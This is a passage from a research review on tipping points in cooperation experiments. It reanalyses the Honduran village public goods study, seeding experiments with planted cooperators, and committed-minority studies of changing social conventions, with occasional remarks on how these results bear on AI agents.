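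Suppose each conditional member does the opposite of what the rule prescribes 5 percent of the time. In a group of ten, at least three of the six conditional members must err together to lift the group from the low state, which happens about once in 450 rounds. In a group of 100, at least 30 of the 60 must err together, which in practice will never happen. The small group therefore eventually escapes the low state while the large group stays in it, the reverse of Macy and Evtushenko's result. *Cooperation for public goods under uncertainty* (Bruggeman and Sprik, 2021) reports a similar pattern in simulations where players conform to their neighbours and all begin by defecting. Once noise passed a critical level, the players suddenly moved to cooperation, and this level was much lower in small networks. With much more noise, they switched between cooperating and defecting at random.

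Group size also matters when groups are random samples from a larger population. Granovetter considers crowds of 100 drawn from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. The city as a whole looks ready to riot, but in about half of these crowds at most one person does, because either nobody has a threshold of 0, or one person does and nobody has a threshold of 1 percent. Chance differences in membership are larger in small groups and partly explain why such groups behave differently. If experimenters draw groups of five from the 20/60/20 population, about 6 percent of the groups will contain three or more unconditional givers, and giving will end high however the others start. Another 6 percent will contain three or more free-riders, and giving cannot stay high.

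### Thresholds in payoffs

The threshold in the 20/60/20 group comes from how its members behave, so it can arise even in the linear public goods game, where the payoffs have no threshold. In other games, the payoffs themselves have a threshold, which gives even players who care only about their own earnings a reason to respond to what others do.

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) studies the collective-risk game. Each member of a group starts with an endowment and either contributes a fixed part of it or keeps it all. If too few contribute, there is some probability, called the risk, that everyone loses whatever they have left. For example, a group of six might need three contributors, with endowments of 10, a contribution of 1 and a risk of 50 percent. If exactly two others contribute, a player who also contributes keeps 9 for certain,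 while one who doesn't has an equal chance of keeping 10 or nothing, which averages 5. If three or more others contribute, the group is already safe and contributing only costs the player 1. If one or none do, the player's contribution cannot save the group.

In Santos and Pacheco's model, players copy those who earn more. Without risk, contributors die out however many there are at first. When the risk is high enough relative to the cost, a tipping point appears. Contributors still die out if their initial share is below it, but if they start above it, the population settles at a mix of contributors and free-riders. Requiring more contributors per group raises both the tipping point and the level of cooperation beyond it. But in simulations of a population of only 50, with mutations and copying errors, players spent most of their time cooperating whatever the initial share of contributors,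 because chance moved the population past the tipping point.

N-person stag hunts are another family of such games. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of lionesses in Namibia, whose method of hunting fails with two animals, works with three and works better with four. A public good of this kind produces nothing until enough members contribute, and then produces more with each further contributor. If the return is high enough, the population again has a tipping point, unless it is hardly bigger than a single group. Pacheco and colleagues show that copying the more successful cannot produce a tipping point in the linear game, because the earnings gap between contributors and free-riders is the same whatever share of the population contributes. Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation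 through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, find that a less abrupt, S-shaped return, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, can also sustain high contributions.

In the laboratory version of the collective-risk game, researchers have to look at contributions as well as outcomes. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment, in which groups of six people with 40 euros each had ten rounds to collect 120 euros. When failure carried a 90 percent chance of losing all remaining money, about half of the groups succeeded. A group that collected 118 euros would have failed and one that collected 120 would have succeeded, even though their members had behaved almost identically. Because the rules themselves divide groups into successes and failures, this division alone does not show that there was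 a tipping point in how much players gave.

*Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) shows that conditional behaviour can matter with linear payoffs too. In its simulations, players sit on a grid and play in overlapping groups of five, and some contribute only if enough others in the group are willing to. The most cautious type, which requires all four others to be willing, drove out free-riders even when pooling contributions barely increased them. These players stopped contributing wherever they bordered free-riders, which left the free-riders with nobody to exploit. But the result depends on fixed neighbours and does not appear when everyone mixes with everyone, which is closer to the position of many assistants using one service.

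A threshold can lie in the agents' behaviour or in the payoffs, and different changes remove each kind. A threshold in behaviour may vanish when a new model replaces the agents, or when training on their own earnings teaches them to stop matching others. A threshold in payoffs remains when the agents change, because it belongs to the service or the game. One can find out which kind a group has by computing what an agent would gain or lose by contributing at each level of the others' contributions. If the figure is constant, as in the linear game, any tipping must come from behaviour. On a shared service, such tipping would show in the requests that agents send as well as in the response times.

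### Telling the cases apart

An experimenter who suspects a tipping point should start groups at many levels, including one just below and one just above the suspected threshold. In the 20/60/20 group, starts of 48 and 52 percent are 4 points apart in the first round and 60 points apart in the next. In the linear model, a gap can only shrink, though it may do so slowly. A small gap that reliably widens is therefore good evidence of tipping, even in a short experiment, but a large gap that has not yet closed is weak evidence.

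The experimenter has to set the starting levels, not just observe them. Suppose some groups follow the rule 0.5 + 0.8c and others, with more generous members, follow 1.5 + 0.8c. Contributions settle at 2.5 in the first kind of group and 7.5 in the second. If the more generous members also contribute more at the start, high starting contributions will predict high final ones almost perfectly, even though neither kind of group has a tipping point and each would settle at the same level from a different start. An experimenter can easily set the start for AI agents by writing the first round's contributions into the history they read. Experimenters should also report each group's results separately. Close to a tipping point, Andersson and colleagues' simulations divided about equally between full cooperation and full defection, so the average was near the middle, where hardly any population ended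 up.

The experimenter has to replace any seeds with ordinary agents, and can then use the rate at which giving declines to estimate how many more rounds to run. With a slope of 0.8, half of the distance to the resting level disappears in about three rounds. With a slope of 0.95, this takes between thirteen and fourteen. If ten rounds reduce a gap from 6 to 3.6, the linear model predicts a gap of about 0.5 after fifty, which the experimenter can check by running the fifty rounds. If the gap stops shrinking well before that, this is evidence of more than one resting level.

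A longer run will also show which states noise eventually disrupts. The group of ten with 5 percent errors would stay in its low state through almost any laboratory experiment, then leave it after a few hundred rounds without any intervention. Agents that consult a shared service every few seconds would complete that many rounds in under an hour.

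## The Honduran village experiment and its 60 percent threshold

The claim that an early majority of contributors leads a group to lasting cooperation rests largely on one field experiment. Between June 2022 and June 2023, Papamichalis and colleagues ran a linear public goods game with 2,591 people in 134 villages in Copán, a department in western Honduras. They invited 40 randomly chosen residents of each village, and the 15 to 20 who took part played in groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras per round. The researchers doubled the pool and split it equally, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 lempiras to every player in the group.

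The experimenters assigned players to groups at random and kept the groups together for ten rounds. Players made their choices on tablets and saw one another only as avatars. They knew their groupmates came from the same village but not who they were. After each round, they learned the group's result and their own earnings. The experimenters did not tell players how many rounds there would be, which removed the temptation to stop giving just before a known end. Players earned between 98 and 290 lempiras per session, in a region where a typical day's cash income is about 50.

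The study is still a working paper, and its latest version dates from December 2025. In late November 2026, no journal version was on the list of recent papers kept by the Human Nature Lab, the Yale group to which Papamichalis and Christakis belong.

### Two paths

Average giving fell from just over 7 lempiras in the first round to about 6 in the last, much as it does in laboratory experiments. But the variance of players' contributions also rose by nearly 25 percent.

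| Number of players who gave | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 165 | 224 |
| all 12 lempiras | 223 | 227 |
| less than 6 lempiras | 1,064 | 1,341 |
| 6 lempiras or more | 1,527 | 1,250 |

After the third round, the distribution of contributions had two humps, one on each side of 6 lempiras. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to the contributions, which assumes each player is in one of two unobserved states in each round and estimates how often players switch. Players gave an average of 4.09 lempiras in the Low state and 9.05 in the High state. From one round to the next, High players had a 97.4 percent chance of staying High, and Low players had a 99.1 percent chance of staying Low.

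For each village, the researchers then took the share of players whose first contribution was above 5.75 lempiras and used it to estimate the village's chance of finishing High. That chance rose steeply with the share and passed 50 percent when about 60 percent of players started above 5.75 lempiras (95 percent confidence interval, 55 to 64 percent).

An appealing explanation for these findings is that the falling average combines two patterns. When many players start generously, they see generous partners and match them, which gives the others a reason to continue, while in groups where few start generously, the same matching keeps everyone's giving low. A bad start is hard to reverse because players leave the Low state only about a third as often as they leave the High one.

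The mechanism proposed by Papamichalis and colleagues is that players respond to what their groupmates gave. They estimate that players give 1.008 lempiras more when their groupmates' average in the previous round was one lempira higher. For each extra lempira that groupmates had given on average, the odds that a low giver moved up across the 6-lempira line were 57 percent higher, and the odds that a high giver dropped back across it were 39 percent lower. A forecast based on a player's first three choices ranks someone who will finish High above someone who will not 83 percent of the time. If this account is right, a village could secure lasting cooperation just by recruiting enough early contributors.

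### The crossing at 5.75 lempiras

Papamichalis and colleagues call 5.75 lempiras the tipping point in giving. They found it by calculating how much players at each level of giving changed their contribution in the next round. On average, players who had given less than 5.75 gave more the next time, and players who had given more than 5.75 gave less.

Contributions move towards 5.75 from both sides, whereas they would move away from a tipping point. This makes 5.75 an attractor, which is also how Papamichalis and colleagues describe it. They found only one crossing, but two durable paths with a tipping point between them would produce three: a low attractor, a high attractor and an unstable level in the middle.

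The crossing also does not show that everybody is heading for 5.75 lempiras. Someone who gives 12 lempiras can only stay there or go down, and anyone who has just given more than usual will probably give less next time. Papamichalis and colleagues attribute 62 percent of the variance in contributions to lasting differences between players, 3 percent to differences between villages, and 34 percent to variation within a player's own choices. Suppose each player varies from round to round around a steady personal level. With those proportions, and with average giving falling by about 0.1 lempiras a round, contributions would seem to drift towards roughly 6 lempiras even if nobody influenced anybody.

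### The two-state model over a longer game

Both states in the hidden Markov model look permanent over ten rounds, but players do leave them, and they leave the High state more often. If the rates stayed constant, the share of High players would settle where as many players enter the state as leave it:

share High × 0.026 = share Low × 0.009.

The long-run High share is therefore 0.009 / 0.035, or about 26 percent, wherever the players start. Papamichalis and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their estimates. The table applies their rates to two imaginary populations.

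| Round | Share High, if everyone starts High | Share High, if everyone starts Low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 80% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 21% |
| 100 | 28% | 25% |

The gap at round 10 is closing slowly, with about half of any difference disappearing every 19 rounds or so. It looks like lock-in because a ten-round game is too short to show the convergence. The model therefore implies that no path is durable, which contradicts the claim it is supposed to establish.

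The model gives all players in the same state the same chance of switching, so its 26 percent figure is not a forecast for real villages. If some villagers always give a lot and others never do, the population will not settle at 26 percent. The estimated rates also vary enormously with the method, and the paper contains four sets of them.

| Method | High to Low, per round | Low to High, per round | Implied long-run High share |
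|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state model in the main text | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26% |
| Two-state model in the appendix | 16.5% | 24.1% | 59% |
| Counts of players crossing 6 lempiras | 19.5% | 18.5% | 49% |
| Regression predicting those crossings | 37.2% | 39.2% | 51% |

Some of this spread is expected, because a hidden Markov model treats a single low contribution by a generous player as noise, whereas a simple count treats it as a drop. But the model's two versions differ by a factor of six or more, and the states look nearly permanent only in the main-text version. In the raw choices, 43 percent of players crossed the 6-lempira line at least twice and only 10 percent crossed it exactly once, so most of those who crossed it also crossed back. Players still differed from one another in a lasting way.

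Papamichalis and colleagues also sorted the players' ten-round histories into clusters, and two clusters fitted better than three or more. The measure they used cannot compare two clusters with one, so it could not have shown that players lie along a continuum. A third of the 1,826 players in the High cluster gave less than 6 lempiras in the last round.

### A village threshold without contact between groups

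The 60 percent figure describes villages, although the paper's abstract applies it to groups. The three or four groups in a village played separate games, and players saw only their own group's results. If 12 of a village's 20 players begin High, there could be three of them in each of four groups, or five in each of two groups and one in each of the other two. The village's early share is 60 percent in both cases, but the players have very different partners. Any tipping point would operate within each group, so the village's share would measure it only imprecisely.

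It is also unclear what counts as a village finishing High. In the appendix, Papamichalis and colleagues say a player finishes High by giving more than a set amount in round 10, but they give no equivalent rule for villages. They also define the early share in two ways. In the results it is the share of players who gave more than 5.75 lempiras in round 1, but in the introduction it is the share who gave more than the average in the first few rounds, which is stricter because the average in round 1 was over 7 lempiras.

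A natural rule is that a village finishes High if at least half of its players do. Under that rule, the persistence of individual habits is enough to produce a threshold near 60 percent. Of the 1,527 players who gave at least 6 lempiras in the first round, 1,055 (69 percent) also did so in the last. Of the 1,064 who began lower, only 195 (18 percent) finished High. If a share s of a village's players start High, the expected share at the end is

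0.691 × s + 0.183 × (1 − s),

which equals one half when s is about 62 percent. This calculation is not in the paper. It uses only the totals for all the villages together, with no information about who played with whom, and yet its answer falls inside the published interval of 55 to 64 percent. The threshold is above one half because high givers dropped more often than low givers rose, so a village needs a surplus of high starters to finish even.

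Chance can explain why the curve is so steep. The next table shows hypothetical villages of 20 players who stay High or change sides independently of one another, with the probabilities above.

| Players who start High | Expected share High at the end | Chance that at least half finish High |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 39% | 17% |
| 12 of 20 | 49% | 55% |
| 16 of 20 | 59% | 87% |

The expected share rises by only 10 points at each step, but a High finish goes from unlikely to very likely. Sorting villages into two classes makes a gradual difference look abrupt. Papamichalis and colleagues define the 60 percent mark as the early share at which a village has an even chance of finishing High, so their statement that villages near or above the mark very likely finish High cannot be true of those near it.

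Players may still have influenced each other, and any such influence is already reflected in the 69 and 18 percent. But the village curve would look much the same with or without a tipping point, so it is not evidence for one. Testing for a tipping point requires checking whether high starters stayed High more often when their own groupmates had also started High.

### How closely players followed their groupmates

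The paper's estimates of this influence range from nothing to exact matching.

| Method | Extra giving when groupmates gave one lempira more last round |
|---|---|
| Mixed model with personal and village traits | 0.005 |
| Simpler mixed model | 0.74 |
| Changes within each player over time | 0.75 |
| Instrumental variable | 1.01 |

Papamichalis and colleagues regard the near-zero slope as merely descriptive because, they say, the model behind it omits the player's own previous contribution and does not properly remove stable differences between players or changes over time within a village. However, the published table for that model does include the player's own previous contribution. The 0.74 came from the simpler mixed model, a regression that gives each player a personal baseline and, here, a personal degree of responsiveness. That model has fewer controls than the one behind the near-zero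 slope. Their explanation therefore leaves most of the conflict unresolved.

The estimate near one comes from a technique for separating influence from coincidence. Groupmates may raise their giving together because something else has affected them all. To avoid mistaking this for influence, researchers use an instrument, something that changes what the groupmates gave but has no other connection with what the player gives now. Papamichalis and colleagues use the groupmates' average two rounds earlier, which predicts their average in the previous round extremely well, as a good instrument should. But it must also be true that, after allowing for each player's usual level of giving and for village-wide changes, what the groupmates gave in round 4, for example, is related to the player's giving in round 6 only through what the groupmates gave in round 5.

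That is hard to believe, because the player saw the result of round 4 and may well remember it. The students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, for example, based their expectations more on what they had already expected than on the latest round. If a group becomes discouraged for several rounds, its members will give less in rounds 4, 5 and 6 alike. The player also influences the groupmates, whose giving in round 4 may have been a response to what the player gave in round 3.

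Papamichalis and colleagues tried other instruments that make better use of the random assignment to groups. One combined the traits of a player's groupmates with changes over time in other villages. Used alone, this instrument gave a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.90, which includes 0 (no influence) but excludes 1 (one-for-one matching).

Another analysis used groupmates' traits, such as gender and religion, to predict what they gave in the same round, and found that their giving had almost no effect on the player's own. Papamichalis and colleagues take this to mean that players do not imitate each other within a round, which they could not have done anyway. But a player's groupmates have the same traits in all ten rounds. If their traits make them generous in this round, they were probably generous in the last one too, so if players had matched the previous round one for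 one, this estimate should also have been close to one. The traits predict giving only moderately well, and the estimate may be imprecise, but it suggests that the influence was weak.

A simpler check is whether members of the same group contributed similar amounts. If players followed their groupmates closely, the groups should have drifted apart. With a slope of 0.74, any difference between two groups in how much their members were inclined to give would eventually grow nearly fourfold. Yet when Papamichalis and colleagues divided the variance in contributions, differences between groups in the same village accounted for 0.0 percent of it. This is hard to reconcile with strong matching. Independent researchers could look for the reason in the data and code, which Papamichalis and colleagues promise to deposit before publication.

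Players may respond to one another even when the average slope is near zero. Papamichalis and colleagues classify 48 percent of the players as conditional cooperators from the way they played, 8.5 percent as free-riders and 3 percent as hump-shaped. The conditional cooperators had a slope of about 0.34. The remaining 40 percent had a slope of about −0.37, meaning that they gave less after others gave more. Across all the players, these responses nearly cancel out. The classification is partly circular because it sorts players by the same responses that the slopes measure. But 76 percent of players fell into the same type in both halves of the game, compared with about 40 percent if the labels were random, so some of the differences are probably real. Even a group of only these conditional cooperators would be far from a tipping point, which requires a slope above 1 over some range.

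If the estimate near one is correct after all, early rounds matter a great deal, because a group whose members match one another exactly stays at the level where it starts, whether that is 4 lempiras or 9. But such a group has no threshold to pass, and each extra lempira has the same effect. A tipping point would also require the response to steepen in the middle of the range, and Papamichalis and colleagues found no strong curvature.

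### A model of players who avoid the norm

Papamichalis and colleagues also offer a mathematical model in which a population splits in two. A player who contributes c gets

satisfaction = money + d × √c − h × exp(−k × (c − norm)²),

where d is how much the player enjoys giving and the norm is what the groupmates gave on average in the previous round. The last term is a penalty. It is largest when the player gives exactly the norm, and it shrinks as the player moves away from the norm in either direction, with h and k setting its size and reach. These players therefore dislike doing what the others did. Conditional cooperators do the opposite.

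Without the penalty, each player has a single best contribution of (d / 1.2)², up to the limit of 12, because each lempira contributed costs a net 0.6 and the pleasure of giving one more shrinks as giving rises. With the penalty, a population that has gathered at this level may split into high and low givers, which biologists call evolutionary branching. Players at this level are all giving the norm, and if 2 × k × h is large enough, those who give slightly more or slightly less do better.

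The villagers showed almost no sign of the dislike of the norm that branching requires. For the median player, with a d of 2.8, the best contribution is about 5.4 lempiras, and branching requires 2 × k × h to exceed about 0.055. Papamichalis and colleagues estimated that 2 × k × h was below 0.1 for about 96 percent of players. When they repeated the estimate with two other curves for the pleasure of giving, it was zero throughout, and a population without this dislike does not branch.

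The same estimates support a simpler explanation. The middle half of the players had values of d between 1.9 and 3.4, which correspond to best contributions of 2.5 to 8 lempiras. People who differ this much in how they feel about giving will separate into high and low givers even if their groupmates don't influence them. Copies of a single language model with identical prompts would not differ in this way. If these differences explain the Honduran paths, there is no reason to expect the same paths in self-play, whatever the early share. A population of several different models might still show them.

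Papamichalis and colleagues fitted the data with an imitation model in which players copy one another, with a slight bias towards copying low givers. The model underestimates the persistence of low giving. It predicts that 35 percent of players who start Low will finish High, but only 18 percent did.

### Friends and central villagers

Before the game, the researchers asked villagers to name their friends, and players named seven on average. Players gave about 0.03 lempiras more per round for each additional friend. Men gave 0.57 more than women, and players with more schooling gave slightly more. In a projection based on the observed transitions, increasing the number of friends by one standard deviation (about 4.5) raised the final share of high givers only from 51.3 to 52.2 percent. Increasing groupmates' giving in the first five rounds by one standard deviation raised it to 64.6 percent,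 though this projection assumes that the association between groupmates' giving and a player's own is causal.

Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that early, high contributions by socially central people steer groups onto the high-contribution path. People with more friends did give slightly more. But the game was anonymous, so players couldn't tell whether a generous contributor was well connected, and central people had no way to exert special influence. They might do so in a village water project, where neighbours can see who contributes, but an anonymous game can't test that.

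### Observed and assigned starts

The researchers did not assign how many high givers each village started with, so villages with more generous residents may have given more at both the start and the end, even if early contributions had no effect on later ones.

An earlier trial among villages in the same region avoided this problem. *Induction of Social Contagion Across Diverse Outcomes in Structured Experiments* (2024) describes how researchers mapped the social networks of 24,702 people in 176 villages and offered some households a 22-month programme of health education. They randomly assigned each village a share of households to receive the programme and a method for choosing them, either at random or by asking people to name friends. The researchers could therefore attribute differences between villages to the share they had set. The public goods game included no such random assignment,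 and Papamichalis and colleagues recommend randomised seeding as a next step.

The experiment's existing data would allow a better test for a tipping point than the village curve. Within each village, random assignment gave some players generous groupmates and others stingy ones, and everyone made their first contribution before anyone could influence them. One could compare the later giving of players who began at the same level, according to how many of their four groupmates had started High. A sudden jump between, say, one such groupmate and two would be evidence of a tipping point within groups. An even rise would mean that players influence each other without a threshold, and a flat line would mean that changes in giving depend on the players themselves, not on their groups.

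## Planted cooperators and committed minorities in human groups

The Honduran researchers measured each village's initial generosity but did not control it. Other researchers have set the share of cooperators themselves, by planting players who follow fixed instructions in a group. If the remaining players then give more, the planted players must have caused the increase.

### Seeds in a network

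In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) put 24 online players in a network where each had five neighbours. Players received 10 points in each of ten rounds and saw what every neighbour contributed. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and to each of their neighbours.

In 30 of these games, a computer controlled four of the players. These four gave the full 10 points in every round of some games and nothing in every round of others. The human players did not know that a computer might be among their neighbours. Suri and Watts placed the computer players so that, in four of the five types of network they tried, every human had exactly one as a neighbour. Computer players that gave the full amount raised the other 20 players' contributions, and those that gave nothing lowered them.

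Depending on the network, each extra point from the generous seeds brought between 0.8 and 1.4 extra points from the 20 humans combined. Suri and Watts do not calculate the response slope, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If the humans together give one extra point for each extra point from the seeds, each human gives 0.2 points more for every extra point from the neighbouring seed. The average amount given by that human's five neighbours, one seed and four humans, then rises by (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.36 points. The slope is therefore about 0.2 / 0.36, or 0.56, and it ranges from 0.49 to 0.66 across the five networks. If people respond this weakly at every level of giving, they have no tipping point.

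In another 20 games, Suri and Watts moved the four seeds into two adjacent pairs. Some players now had two seeds as neighbours, while others were two steps from the nearest seed. Players next to two seeds gave more than players in games without seeds, but less than players next to one seed in the earlier games. Suri and Watts suggest that too many unconditional givers tempt people to free-ride, which would fit the hump-shaped tables of some of the Zurich students. Players two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions in games without seeds, so the seeds seemed to influence only their direct neighbours.

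With a slope of 0.56, any further spread would be hard to detect. Suppose a seed leads two of a player's five neighbours to give 1 point more each. The five neighbours' average rises by 0.4 points, so the player gives about 0.2 points more out of 10. Contributions varied a lot from game to game, so an effect that small could easily go undetected in 20 games. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong chain reaction, but only weak evidence against a small one.

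### Cascades among strangers

A year earlier, Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*, had reported that cooperation spreads from person to person to person. They reanalysed an experiment without planted cooperators, in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four, with new groups every round and no two people meeting twice. Because the groups were random, being placed with a generous stranger was in effect a weak form of seeding.

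A player gave 0.19 units more in the next round, to a new set of strangers, for each extra unit that one groupmate had given. The player gave 0.07 units more for each extra unit given by someone whom that groupmate had met a round earlier. Fowler and Christakis found that this influence reached one person further only in a version of the game where players could pay to punish each other. They estimate that one extra unit given in the first round led other people to give three more units over the rest of the game.

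The two studies agree closely on how strongly people respond. If all three groupmates gave one unit more, a player would give about 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 more, almost exactly the slope in the network games. (The true figure is probably a little lower, because the statistical method estimates what people would give if they could go below 0 or above the full 20 units.)

A step means something different in the two designs. In Suri and Watts's games everyone keeps the same neighbours, so influence can reach a distant player only through the people in between. When groups are reshuffled, people carry their experience into the next group. Suri and Watts point out that distance in the resulting network is partly a measure of time, and that an effect two steps away partly reflects how a person's past affects their own present behaviour. The effect at the third step is also much too large for a simple chain.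 The direct effect in the version with punishment is 0.18. Three successive responses of that size multiply to less than 0.006, but the reported effect is 0.06.

Cooperation can decline despite the tripling, because withholding a unit spreads in the same way as giving one. Contributions in the version without punishment fell over the six rounds. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) later found person-to-person spread under several sets of punishment rules. The spread lasted longer and went further where punishing cost little and hurt the target badly.

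### One dependable contributor

A seed should matter more in a small group, where it is a larger share of what each player sees. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, studied groups of four in which someone contributed in every round. They first looked for such people in other researchers' data, where 9 of 35 groups had at least one. In a second set of data, 13 of 40 players contributed in every round when each unit contributed returned 0.75, but only 6 of 68 did when it returned 0.30. In groups with a consistent contributor, the other members gave more than members of groups without one.

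That comparison cannot show who influenced whom. When researchers ask people to fill in a full contribution table, very few give a fixed amount whatever the others do. Many of the consistent contributors were therefore probably conditional cooperators who happened to have generous partners. Similarly, *Playing with the Good Guys* reports that giving stayed high among people who had chosen to join groups that donated to charity and declined in the other groups, but this may be because generous people chose each other.

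Weber and Murnighan therefore planted a contributor in two experiments. In each of 20 rounds, players either gave their whole endowment or kept it, and each unit given returned 0.67 to everyone. Groups with a planted contributor gave more, but the size of the difference depends on which control groups one counts. In the first experiment, Weber and Murnighan left out a control group because one of its members had contributed in each of the first 18 rounds. In the second, five of the nine control groups had consistent contributors who were not planted, and the main comparison uses only the other four.

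Leaving out the most cooperative control groups undoes the random assignment. The table shows the average number of rounds, out of the last 16, in which players other than the planted contributors contributed. Its last column includes all the control groups, using the published averages and group sizes.

| | With a planted contributor | Controls, as published | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
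| Second experiment | 11.2 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

After recalculation, planting a contributor still seems to help, but by one or two rounds in sixteen rather than the seven suggested by the published comparison for the second experiment. Even these smaller differences may be due to chance, since the two experiments had only 19 groups with a planted contributor and 15 without.

Weber and Murnighan explain this by saying that a dependable contributor makes giving look like the group's norm. Players in the second experiment reported a more cooperative norm when their group included a planted contributor, but the experimenters asked them only after the game, when they may have been justifying what they had done. Players hardly noticed the planted contributor's influence. When the contributor was presented as a part-time secretary, every player ranked the secretary as the least influential group member.

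### Players who will not defect first

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed 94 people over 20 weekdays, far longer than most experiments last. Each person played up to 400 ten-round games, with a random new partner for every game. In each round, two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors earned 3 each. Someone who defected on a cooperator earned 7, and the cooperator earned 1.

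Everyone knew that round 10 was the last, so defecting in it was tempting. A player who expected defection in round 10 had a reason to defect in round 9, and so on for earlier rounds. For about a week, players did defect earlier and earlier. Then this trend stopped, with most games still cooperative until near the end. Over the whole experiment, players cooperated in more than 84 percent of their choices.

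Mao and colleagues attribute this to 36 players, almost 40 percent, whom they call resilient cooperators. These players cooperated until their partner defected, and they kept to this policy in at least 80 percent of their games after the first week, though it earned them less than the other players made. They differed from seed agents because nobody planted them and they stopped cooperating with a partner who defected.

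The more resilient partners there are, the less other players gain on average by defecting early. Against a resilient partner, a player who waits until round 10 to defect earns 5 + 7 = 12 points over the last two rounds, while one who defects from round 9 earns 7 + 3 = 10. Against a partner who also plans to defect in round 9 or 10, defecting from round 9 earns 2 points more than waiting.

To find out how many resilient players are needed to sustain cooperation, Mao and colleagues simulated 100 players, some of them resilient and the rest choosing whatever had the best prospects against the partners they had met so far. With no resilient players, defection started earlier and earlier until it reached the first round. With 40 percent, cooperation held for at least 4,000 games. Preventing a complete collapse took about 10 percent, but that figure comes only from the simulation, because the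 researchers never varied the share among real people. A population just above 10 percent would also cooperate much less than one with 40 percent, because the first defection came in a later round as the share rose.

### Overturning a convention

The best-known evidence for a tipping point comes from a different kind of game, a coordination game, in which players earn more by making the same choice as others. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name, and the experimenters then added a committed minority who always used another.

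In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25 percent, the old name survived. By the last round, only 6 percent of the ordinary members, on average, used the new one. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, most ordinary members switched. The largest minority to fail was 21 percent and the smallest to succeed was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, the group where the minority succeeded had just one more committed person than the group where it failed.

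Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold in this region from a model in which people use whichever name has been more common among their recent partners. The threshold depends on how many partners they remember. If a quarter of the people someone meets use the new name, a person who remembers three partners will by chance find a majority of new-name users among them about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 1.4 percent for a person who remembers twelve. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everybody else, so a smaller minority can start a wider switch when memories are short. The participants behaved as if they remembered between 9 and 13 partners. For a language model, the equivalent is how much history its context holds.

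In the model, the threshold stays well below half even when people remember more than a hundred partners. But Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to hold everywhere. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021) list earlier estimates from 10 to 40 percent and simulate a population of 327 in which one committed person is enough. Their simulated people talk in groups and can know two names at once. When everyone in a group knows the name a speaker uses, they agree, with some probability, to drop all others.

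Reluctance to drop a name protects the new convention as well as the old one, because people who have picked up the new name from the committed person go on knowing it. When agreement was only about a third as likely as in the standard model, a single committed person overturned the convention in 95 percent of the simulations, but made no progress in the comparison run, where agreement was certain. With even less agreement, a minority of 3 percent spread its name widely but never converted everybody. No laboratory experiment has shown one person overturning a convention among 327 people.

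A group can also stay with a convention that nearly all its members would like to leave. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) had 1,020 students choose between blue and green in 54 groups, most with 20 members. At first, everyone earned more from blue, but the experimenters gradually switched people to earning more from green. Students were paired, and if the two chose different colours, each paid a penalty that was larger when more of the group chose the other colour.

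Let b be the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green has a 1 − q chance of a mismatch and then pays p × (1 − q). Someone who chooses blue has a q chance and pays p × q. Green is the better choice for a person who now prefers it once

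b ≥ p × (1 − q)² − p × q² = p × (1 − 2q),

which means that q must reach at least 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p. This is the threshold that Andreoni and colleagues use. If the benefit is 40 percent of the largest penalty, for example, the threshold is 30 percent.

When the experimenters set the threshold at 23 or 30 percent, 11 of 12 groups changed to green, but at 43 percent none of six did. When members chose the penalties themselves, the penalties were so high that the average threshold was 40 percent, and five of six groups stayed with blue. At the 43 percent threshold, an opinion poll showing members how many others preferred green led five of six groups to change, without any committed minority. Offering a reward to those who led the change worked in only three of six groups, because it did not benefit the people who had to follow.

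### Matching pays in one game and costs in the other

These thresholds do not carry over to public goods games. The table compares what a player gains by joining the others in a naming game, where a match earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1, and in Suri and Watts's public goods game.

| Share of others who use the new name, or give everything | Gain from using the new name instead of the old | Gain from giving 10 points instead of 0 |
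|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | −6 |
| 25% | −1 | −6 |
| 50% | 0 | −6 |
| 75% | +1 | −6 |
| 100% | +2 | −6 |

In the naming game, a committed minority has to persuade people to act against their own interests only until about half of the partners each person remembers use the new name. After that, using the new name is in that person's interest. Planted cooperators in the public goods game never reach such a point, because giving leaves a player 6 points worse off than not giving, even when everyone else gives everything.

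In Centola's groups, minorities of 25 to 27 percent won over between 72 and 100 percent of the ordinary members. Weber and Murnighan's first experiment had a minority of about the same size, one planted contributor in a group of four, but the other three players contributed 59 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent without a planted contributor, counting all the control groups. Suri and Watts say cooperation did not spread through their networks because nobody has to respond to a neighbour's generosity. When a neighbour adopts a new convention, by contrast, a person must follow or lose money, and then so must the next neighbour along.

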